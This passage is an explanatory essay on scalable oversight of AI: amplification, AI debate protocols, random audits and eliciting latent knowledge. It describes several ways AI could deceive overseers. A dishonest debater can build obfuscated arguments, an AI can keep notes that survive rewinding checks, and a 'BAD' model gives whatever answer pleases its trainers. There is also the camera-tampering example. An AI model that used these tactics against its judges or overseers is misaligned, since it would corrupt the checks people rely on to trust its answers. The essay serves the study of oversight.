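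*Recursive Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the original cycle of amplification and distillation. A model handles a very long text by calling itself on parts of it. The researchers recorded a large model doing this three times on each of 750 tasks, then trained a model about one-sixtieth its size on the best recordings, and the small model improved substantially. This supports Christiano's idea as a way to make models more capable. But no person chose the smaller questions or decided how to combine the answers, and the human's idea of a good answer was supposed to enter through those choices.

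People can also be left almost entirely out of systems that are meant to include them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI split questions into parts and passed a part to a person only when its confidence was below 80%. On one set of questions, about one part reached a person for every 20 questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. An AI split each question and filled in the parts it was confident about, and human raters could edit its answers. Three raters' combined accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions the AI had got wrong on its own, where human judgment was most needed, their accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it. Splitting up these questions did not help people see the AI's mistakes,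 though the researchers caution that they only compared conditions and can't be sure the help caused the difference.

The people sometimes had very little left to do. On one set of questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts. In Christiano's proposal, by contrast, a person directs the work and the AI answers their questions. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

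### How mistakes build up

Even careful people would make many mistakes in the process that takes 556 working years. If each of the 1,111,111 people were right 99.9% of the time, about 1,100 answers would be wrong. Most of these errors might not matter, such as a misreading of an irrelevant page. Others could change the final answer, and the people above might have no way to notice. In Ought's relay experiment, one wrong line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people.

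One remedy is to ask for each answer several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move ruins the solution. They had language models choose each move separately and collected answers until one was ahead by k votes. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

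p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that is right 99% of the time would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. If each answer had to win by four votes, the model would make a mistake about once in 96 million moves and have about a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, as it almost always was in the puzzle. HCH, however, consists of copies of one person, and the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. If a lawyer misunderstands a legal term, a hundred copies of that lawyer will vote for the same wrong reading. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for moves in a puzzle but harder for opinions about a contract.

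Some mistakes may also spread because they are persuasive. A person near the bottom might come up with a false but alarming argument, and the people above might pass it on because they find it convincing. Such an argument has many chances to arise among a million answers, and the most persuasive ones are the most likely to reach the top. This could happen even if everyone were honest and doing their best.

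### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known critique of the proposal in 2018, and Christiano replied to it point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning people may not be well-meaning itself. The man in Searle's Chinese room may be kind, but he can't make the room's answers kind because he doesn't understand them.

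Yudkowsky asked how people who each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could together invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might do it by following instructions that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not influence how the system used the method.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he thought AI systems become misaligned because something in them optimizes for the wrong goal, not by accident. The plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. He accepted that if people in the system unknowingly carried out a harmful search for solutions, "we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would help settle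 it.

The experiments so far are too small for that. Yudkowsky's objection also applies much more strongly to some verdicts than others. A lawyer can understand every step from the long contract to the conclusion that the clients can't leave. A million people could each do a small part of the AI's arithmetic for the four-line clause, but like the students in the stadium, none of them would understand the result.

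Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could imitate people well enough. He argued that it would be harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like the 19th-century master Shusaku than one that beats him. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe. An imperfect imitation might contain harmful behaviour that people couldn't detect. For example, people could easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it secretly does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals.

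Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and didn't want to rely on it. Instead, a stronger, amplified system would examine the weaker model's internal reasoning during training, and other techniques would look for situations where the model might behave badly. Christiano considered both tasks hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach would fail. Examining the model's reasoning requires the overseer to know what the model knows, a property Christiano later called universality.

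A less dramatic problem with imitation has appeared in practice. Wu and colleagues trained their model to combine summaries, using summaries that earlier models had written. Once trained, it had to combine its own, which were slightly different. The problem was worse at higher levels, where each summary depended on more of the model's earlier work.

Yudkowsky estimated that one way to make the imitation trustworthy would need about a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this would be unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly keep the method from being used, because developers would choose a faster one. So the method has to save nearly all of the 556 years, and any extra checks on the imitation have to add little computation.

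Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether more thinking always leads to better answers. Yudkowsky described a program whose Go moves improve with more thinking time, but only up to a point. Training it to imitate the moves it finds with more time would not take it past that point. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. It is a separate question whether people would still endorse the answers they reached that way.

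In the 2016 essay that introduced HCH, Christiano wrote that it was unclear whether the process would continue to reflect the person's judgment as it became more capable. A cautious person might refuse to act on any argument they don't fully understand, which would make the answers more likely to serve their interests but leave many questions unanswered. A less cautious person could use ideas that no single copy understands, but might approve something they would have rejected if they had understood it. Christiano did not know whether even a prudent person could make the process both capable and faithful.

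## Checking a few steps in place of all of them

When a distilled model does nearly all of the work of amplification, someone still has to check its work. Checking every step would take most of the effort that using the model saves, so developers would like to check a few steps and infer whether the rest are correct. Whether they can depends on how they choose the steps and how many mistakes it takes to make the final answer wrong.

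### Random audits

Checking steps at random is a good way to detect careless work but a poor way to find a single mistake. Suppose an AI's verdict on the long contract rests on 1,000 steps, and one false step is enough to make the verdict wrong. If exactly one step is false, a lawyer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the lawyer would need to check 950 steps, which is almost as much work as checking all of them. If 100 steps were false, the same 20 checks would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

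In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study audits in which the checker can also make mistakes. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer compares randomly chosen entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has J requirements and violates at least one of them, each check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the AI defends the schedule.

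But suppose the organizer misreads one entry in 100 and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict. Then 20 checks would reject a perfect schedule about 18% of the time, and 100 checks would reject it about 63% of the time. Each extra check makes any schedule, good or bad, less likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can sometimes keep both kinds of error within set limits when one large check with the same total effort can't, because people compare two entries much more reliably than they verify a long proof. In their worked example, they assumed how hard each check would be for a person rather than measuring it.

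### Letting an opponent choose the step

The lawyer would do much better with help from someone who had already looked for the false step and wanted to expose it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI has this job. They proved that a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two AIs argue. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. But their proof assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. An honest AI might have to search every possible solution to win, which no real model could do.

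Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. They model human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step but that nobody can look inside. A task is then a list of instructions, some of which call for a human judgment. One AI, here called the solver, claims to have carried out the instructions and reached a certain answer. The other, the critic, disputes it. The simplest version of the protocol has three steps:

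1. The solver writes out everything it did. Wherever the instructions call for a human judgment, it writes down its prediction of what a person would say.
2. The critic points to one step that it alleges is wrong.
3. A person judges that step and nothing else. If the step is correct, the solver wins. If it isn't, the critic wins.

If the solver's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. An honest critic can redo the work and point to the first step that differs. If the solver's answer and steps are all correct, the person will side with the solver whichever step the critic chooses. The honest AI wins in both cases, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

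By the theorem, the number of human judgments needed for a task of T steps stays constant as T grows. The honest AI needs on the order of T log T steps, little more than it would need to solve the problem without convincing anyone. For a million steps, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20. In the three-step version above, one human judgment is enough.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript either. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lets the judge read only the lines relevant to the disputed step, and lets each side question separate copies of the other that can't coordinate their answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many times a judge must consult the transcript. For any problem an efficient debate can decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. No method can do better when the answer depends on every part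 of the input.

Developers would use the protocol mainly for training. The two AIs would play against each other many times, relying on their own predictions of human judgment, and a real person would answer only the judge's question. After training, people would trust the solver's answer as long as the critic raised no objection. Nobody would then check even one step, so how well the answers reflected human judgment would depend on how well the training had worked.

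### Caffeine and disagreement between raters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher tells an AI to search for studies and discard any with clear methodological flaws. It should keep only randomized controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, then combine the results statistically and look for reasons they differ. A careful person could check every decision in such a review, but there might be hundreds.

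Raters will disagree about whether a flaw is "clear", so the solver gives a probability. For example, it might predict that three-quarters of raters would call a certain study flawed. If the critic disputes this prediction, the researchers ask a sample of raters, and the solver wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. If the critic doesn't dispute it, a random draw with those odds decides whether the study stays in. Both AIs contribute to the random number, so neither can control the result.

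This version works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. An average over many raters hardly changes if a few of them answer differently, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even flips if any one answer changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K, and the number of human judgments needed grows with K².

A constant number of judgments can still be large. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, settling one challenge would take about 20 million ratings. The aim was to prove that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task. A practical version would presumably use far fewer ratings, but the proof would no longer guarantee the result.

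### When nobody can write the steps out

All of this assumes the solver can write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, considers cases where it can't. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it answer a question in moments, while an argument that people could follow might be as long as the training data. Under the Church–Turing argument, the human version should be at most polynomially longer, but that could still be far too long for the AI to write.

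A natural solution is to write out only the part in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first defends the function line by line. The second then picks a line that relies on a software library and claims that the library doesn't work as the first AI says. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the system uses a different version. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

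This kind of debate is called recursive because each disputed step becomes the subject of a smaller debate. It can greatly reduce how much the solver has to write. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full human version would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the solver writes the 1,000 AI steps, then the 1,000 human steps that explain the one the critic challenges, for a total of 2,000.

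But the critic has to know which of the first 1,000 steps to challenge. When humans could judge every step, the critic could find the error by redoing the work. In the recursive version, a dishonest solver can include steps that neither AI can check. The result may be an obfuscated argument, meaning a long one containing an error that neither AI can locate.

The standard illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, a task believed to be vastly harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then split each range again and again. Almost any small range the judge checks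 will contain no factor, so the dishonest debater will nearly always seem right.

### Obfuscated arguments between people

The problem came up in experiments with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics questions, and the researchers changed the rules whenever they found a way for the dishonest side to win. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers designed a form of cross-examination to commit a debater to one meaning. They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments.

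Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct these arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false but reasonable-sounding claims to support almost any conclusion.

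Honest arguments did not look very different. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when they were less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. Even if a judge could be that sure of each claim, an argument that depended on 60 such claims would have only about a 55% chance of being sound, assuming independent errors.

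In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. One debater says an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the conclusion, and the other disagrees. An honest debater might want to reply that the opponent would have found any mistake, but the judge may have no way to tell whether that is true.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, so the argument must be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. A random audit works under the same conditions. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence, but the expert may still be unable to write down an argument for it that a layperson could check.

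*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses one way to expose a debater who pretends it can check each step. In the factoring example, the honest debater could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the opponent which range contains a factor of the product. The honest debater knows the answer, but the opponent probably can't find it. For some hard problems, though, nobody can efficiently make test questions that have known answers and look like the real ones. The post leaves open when this approach would work.

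### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires the honest side to locate the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and breaks that claim up in turn. In the last round, a person answers one small question. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly judged whether the probability was too high or too low, and loses points if it was wrong.

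Imagine that exactly one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator rates each of them 90% likely to be true. If the prover says that one of these ratings is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time. The other time it will lose 0.9. On average it gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Here the estimator only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt. In the older kind of debate, the critic would have had to guess which claim was false, and would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

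An honest prover can still win if the estimator wrongly rates a true claim as unlikely. To be consistent, the estimator must also underrate some of the smaller claims that support it. The prover can trace these errors through smaller and smaller claims until the estimator contradicts either its own earlier numbers or the person's answer. The possible reward grows in each round, so the final gain exceeds the prover's earlier losses.

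This fails if the argument is too fragile. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 true claims. A dishonest estimator could say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It would then give each claim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but give the conclusion a probability of zero. The prover could gain very little by challenging any of the 100 probabilities.

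Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be "stable". Suppose that, starting from the true answers, something changes each smaller answer with a probability of at most ε. The argument is stable, with a stability parameter ρ, if for every such set of changes:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means a robust argument. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, so the conclusion is that most of the literature supports it. To overturn that conclusion, someone would have to discredit one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If they chose these at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being discredited and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. For the argument that needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100.

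### What stability leaves out

The method is useful only for stable arguments, because the honest prover needs one and must be able to answer every smaller question in it correctly. The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so the method is meant to be safe for all arguments. Even if the dishonest prover uses a fragile and obfuscated argument, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward low.

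This is a serious limitation, because Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell long, fragile arguments that are true from ones that are false. Prover-estimator debate rejects both, so it doesn't accept the false ones, but it can't confirm a true conclusion whose only known proof depends on every step.

The long contract shows how much this might exclude. The verdict "This contract has no serious flaws" depends on every clause being harmless. The most obvious argument for it goes through the clauses one by one and is about as unstable as an argument can be, so in debate too, an AI's objections are easier to confirm than its approvals.

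A claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. A judge who overlooked a shared assumption, like the one behind the ten safety papers, would think the argument far more stable than it is.

The bound on the estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, this factor is already about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training found one. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on some of them.

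The way the first version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition given above. How to train real language models with the protocol remains an open question.

### Fewer assumptions in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If its opponent shows that the argument is too fragile, the first AI loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, with more important claims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that claim.

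Suppose the first AI says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support its conclusion, when most do not. It must then have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support, which is a quarter of those it counted. Checking one of the papers it counted, chosen at random, would catch the AI at least 25% of the time. If it had claimed only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false one could have changed the result, and the opponent might have had to check all 50.

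With d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this is 1 in 64. Running the debate 190 times, with one human judgment per run, would catch a false claim about 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim rested on 99 smaller ones, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

The opponent only has to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claims are false. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy for each AI whatever the other does, and that the guarantee holds for every individual question. Both results improve on prover-estimator debate, though the method still can't handle fragile arguments.

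Li and colleagues also show that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d judgments. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach their judgments. Li and colleagues doubt that the usual mathematical techniques for opening such black boxes can be adapted, since that would require something like reading the code that implements human judgment.

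Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. Their approach uses a single AI, which commits to an answer for every human judgment its result depends on and proves that the result follows from these answers. The checker then compares a few randomly chosen answers with what people say.

Checking a few steps works when the result is robust. Suppose the result would stay the same even if up to 10% of the answers were wrong. A false result then requires more than 10% of the answers to be wrong, and 44 random checks would miss every wrong answer less than 1% of the time, however many answers there were. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. They suggest making a task more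 robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. They also cite a proof that no single-AI method of this kind can work for all computations.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work such checks take by relying on developers' ability to save an AI's state and return to it. Before each question, the checker restores the AI to the same saved state, so the AI can't adjust its answer to fit earlier questions. This fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

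Guan and colleagues tested their method on computations that consulted a small image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker typically consulted the classifier only about 76 times, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The classifier took the place of human judgment, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with people, who get tired and disagree.

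### Seventeen million lines

One invalid step can ruin a mathematical proof, but nobody has to settle for checking only a sample of the steps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

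At one minute per line, a person would need about 140 working years to read the proof, which would cost about $14 million at $50 an hour. Nobody did this, but within a day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Their joint statement, printed in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), explains how.

The communities had to make sure that the program proved the right theorem, because a proof can pass every check and still be worthless if someone stated the theorem incorrectly. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof, and specialists had examined it carefully. The communities put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to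 confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Lean's "kernel", a small program, checked whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Any program can have bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Some of the checkers used on this proof also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The proof was also tested for hidden assumptions, and according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

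Unlike the clerk doing a neural network's arithmetic, someone who checked the Lean proof by hand would apply rules of logic that people understand, and would know that if every step passes, the theorem is true. Reaching the verdict that the proof is correct by hand is therefore impractical rather than impossible, and the kernel saves people the time.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said shortly after the proof's release that no human understood it yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. Mathematicians can know that the theorem is true before they understand why, which may take years.

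Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require the AIs to give Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A proof checker might suit some questions about the long contract, such as whether a definition in the appendix cancels a right granted earlier. But someone would first have to translate the clauses into a formal language and write down what the clients wanted. The lawyer would have to ask the clients, because no library like Mathlib contains that information.

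## Knowledge that more human time does not produce

A lawyer can ask clients what they want, but nobody can tell the lawyer why the four-line clause is dangerous, because no person has learned what the AI learned from millions of contracts. Splitting the verdict into smaller questions doesn't provide that missing knowledge. In 2016, Christiano proposed definitions for describing the exact limits of amplification.

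### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano uses "policy" for anything that turns a question into an answer, such as a person working for an hour or a trained model. He writes A⁺ for the policy that results when a person amplifies a policy A within a fixed time limit, such as one day. One policy is at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise.

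A policy C is "reachable" from A if at least one of these is true:

- A⁺ is at least as good as C.
- There is a policy B, which developers can run efficiently, such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

In practice B would be a distilled model. Any number of such models can follow one another, as long as each is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. Christiano starts from a policy that gives no answers, and would ideally like every policy that developers can run efficiently to be reachable from there.

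An "obstruction" divides the efficient policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never makes it as good as any policy in the upper group. Developers who start in the lower group stay there, however many rounds of amplification they run. If a policy is unreachable, there must be an obstruction between it and the starting point.

### A function that nobody has time to hear

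In Christiano's simplest example of an obstruction, which is deliberately artificial, a person's brain contains a random function, f. Someone reads the person a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and the person replies with a zero or a one. The reply to each sequence never changes, but it has no connection to the reply to any other sequence, so the only way to learn it is to ask the person.

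If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no participant can hear more than N digits. Suppose the assistants can give the value of f only for sequences of up to N digits. A person who consults them can then add only values for other sequences within that limit. The amplified policy is therefore limited to N digits too, as is any model that learns from it. The same is true after every later round, so no amount of amplification gives the value of f for a sequence of N + 1 digits.

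If N is 10, there are 2,046 sequences of one to ten digits. Someone who knew the replies to all of them would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the reply to a particular 11-digit sequence. A million more people with ten seconds each would not improve the odds, but one person with 11 seconds could answer. A large amount of human time in short pieces can therefore be less useful than one slightly longer piece.

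How much this matters depends on what f contains. Christiano points out that if f contains random digits, nobody has a reason to care, since other random digits would do as well. If f contains facts about a person's values, he thinks the loss is tolerable. An AI could know very little about those values and still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control of their AIs, and don't want those AIs to fall behind their competitors. It could act on this understanding and learn the rest later.

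Christiano's worst case is a function that contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI without this information might lose out to one that has it. The contract AI's intuition is this kind of knowledge because it predicts which clauses end in lawsuits. But the intuition isn't random, so lawyers might be able to work out part of it from what they already know about contracts. The random function shows that an obstruction can exist, but not how much useful knowledge humans would miss because of one.

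### A textbook on general relativity

In another of Christiano's examples, people who have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each of them works for only one day. The natural approach requires at least one person to understand the theory, and there may be nothing a person could read or hear in a day that would be enough. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, none of whom had it individually, and they would still have to write sentences that explained the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. He thought the most interesting obstacle to study in experiments with people was concepts slightly too complicated for any one participant to understand.

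This task is impractical rather than impossible, since any of these people might write the textbook after several years of study. The one-day limit exists because developers need many examples of finished work to train a model, and examples that each took years would cost too much. So amplification may fail to reproduce even a verdict that humans could reach if cost were no obstacle, if the work requires one person to learn for a long time.

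If nobody had discovered general relativity, years of study would not be enough either. As with the aether, people would need measurements to tell which theory describes the real world.

### What Alice says and what she thinks

The textbook and the random function concern what a group of people can work out. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) turns to information that a model may already have but not report. He imagines a model that is very good at predicting what a woman called Alice will say next. Trainers can check its predictions against her actual words. To predict them so well, the model may have built up a detailed picture of her thoughts. But it may not be able to answer "What is Alice thinking?", and the trainers have no record of her thoughts to check its answer against.

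Information is "accessible", in Christiano's sense, if people can get it in one of two ways. One is to check it directly, even if only once during training, using other accessible information if necessary. For example, trainers can run an experiment to check what Alice would do if someone offered her a job, but they can't check what she would have done under conditions that nobody can create.

The other route is transfer. The simplest model that correctly answers questions people can check may also correctly answer some they can't. For instance, a model that predicts the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year, particularly if it works by simulating physics and can run the simulation for longer. Christiano called this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether it would make long-term predictions accessible. He thought a model trained to predict Alice's words was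 much less likely to spontaneously describe her thoughts. The model would already have most of what it needed to do so, but it would still need some extra machinery to turn its internal picture into a description people could understand.

Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set that is closed under these two routes, meaning that applying either route to what is in the set never leads outside it. One can imagine building the set in stages, starting with what people can check without help. Each stage adds whatever people can now check by using what is already in the set, and whatever else a model trained on the set would get right. When neither route adds anything new, everything still outside the set is inaccessible.

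A lawyer can read the wording of the four-line clause and use court records to count how many lawsuits involved a particular phrase. The clients can sign the contract and see within a year whether anyone sues. A model that predicts one-year outcomes correctly may also predict ten-year outcomes. But people may never learn from these steps which features of the clause the AI was responding to, or whether the clients would still object to the clause if they understood the danger.

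There are many similar pairs. People can check the balance on a bank statement, but perhaps not how much money they really control. It is easier to observe whether someone coughs than what is happening in their immune system. Christiano also contrasts whether an argument is convincing with whether it is correct. In a debate, the judge's decision directly shows only that one side was more convincing, so the protocol's rules have to ensure that the more convincing side is also right.

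The definition is informal, and its weakest part is its reliance on transfer. One reader objected that the simplest model might give false or misleading answers to the questions nobody can check. Christiano replied that he would count a fact, such as the weight of Neptune, as accessible only if the model transferred to reporting it correctly. The reader answered that people might still have no way to know that it had. If so, a fact can be accessible by Christiano's definition even though the people who need it have no good reason to believe the model's answer. The hope that many hours of human reasoning would reach the right verdict also relies on transfer, because nobody has checked such reasoning at close to the length HCH would require.

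### How an intuition gets into a model

According to Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, developers only know how to train models on accessible information, but they want models that also use inaccessible information. Models acquire inaccessible information because it helps them predict things that people can check. Scientists similarly infer that electrons exist from the behaviour of larger objects, and they may have no better reason to believe the theory than its record of good predictions.

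Christiano worried more about intuition than about scientific theories, which did not particularly worry him because they are usually very simple. Someone may feel sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that Alice doesn't like them, and have little to say in defence of the feeling except that such feelings have usually been right. An AI could have a great many intuitions like this, and people would find them even harder to examine.

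Some intuitions may have ordinary reasons behind them. One reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that writers have exaggerated Ramanujan's flashes of insight. The puzzle about the house numbers reduces to Pell's equation, which is well known, and an experienced mathematician could plausibly notice this within a minute. Getting from there to the kind of formula Ramanujan gave is standard. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan kept before going to Cambridge, believes that Ramanujan worked out every step. If Berndt is right, other people could have reproduced much of this work with enough effort. The contract AI's intuition might also break down into reasons that a lawyer could follow, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

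### Why the honest answer earns no extra reward

Trainers could try to extract a model's knowledge by rewarding it for good explanations. *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* describes how this might go in a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Trainers show a neural network the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it learns to predict them far into the future. They then train it to explain in words why the planets move as they do. They can check the predictions against the sky, but they don't know the law of gravity, so they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, as many false explanations do.

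Christiano sets out the general problem by comparing three models:

1. M predicts what people can check, such as Alice's words, and reports nothing else.
2. M* uses everything M knows to report honestly on what people can't check, such as whether Alice is happy. This is the model the trainers want.
3. BAD also uses everything M knows, but it replaces each question with a different one: "Which answer will make the person training me happiest?"

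Trainers can easily rule out M, because it doesn't give any account of Alice's feelings. They might penalize wrong answers wherever they know the truth, and implausible or inconsistent answers everywhere else. Let L(x, y) be the penalty for giving answer y to question x. Since the trainers work out this penalty from things they can observe, a model that understands the trainers well enough can predict it. BAD simply gives the answer with the lowest penalty. If its predictions of the penalty are perfect, then for every question x:

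L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x))

The honest model can at most equal BAD's score. Suppose trainers grade answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 20 of them. An honest model that knows every correct answer will match the trainers 980 times, while BAD will match them all 1,000 times. If the trainers grade carefully enough to identify and discard those 20 questions, both models will score 980 out of 980, so the honest model still has no advantage.

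A true explanation can also sound worse than a false one. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, using the pattern that he refuses it every third day. "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more sensible, so a trainer who doesn't know how the model made the prediction may well reward the false explanation.

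BAD needs to understand people to do this, so a weak model may not do it well. Christiano expects BAD to match the honest model by the time models reach human level. BAD might also be easier to learn, because it only has to swap one question for another, whereas the honest model needs new machinery to put its knowledge into words. But BAD seems to do unnecessary work, since it first finds the truth and then selects what to say. One reader doubted that this matters much, because an honest model also has to select which of many true statements would be useful to the person asking.

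*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more concrete version of the same problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by choosing actions that it predicts will lead to good camera images. But the camera would also show good images if someone tampered with it and took the diamond. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter" that uses the AI's internal knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

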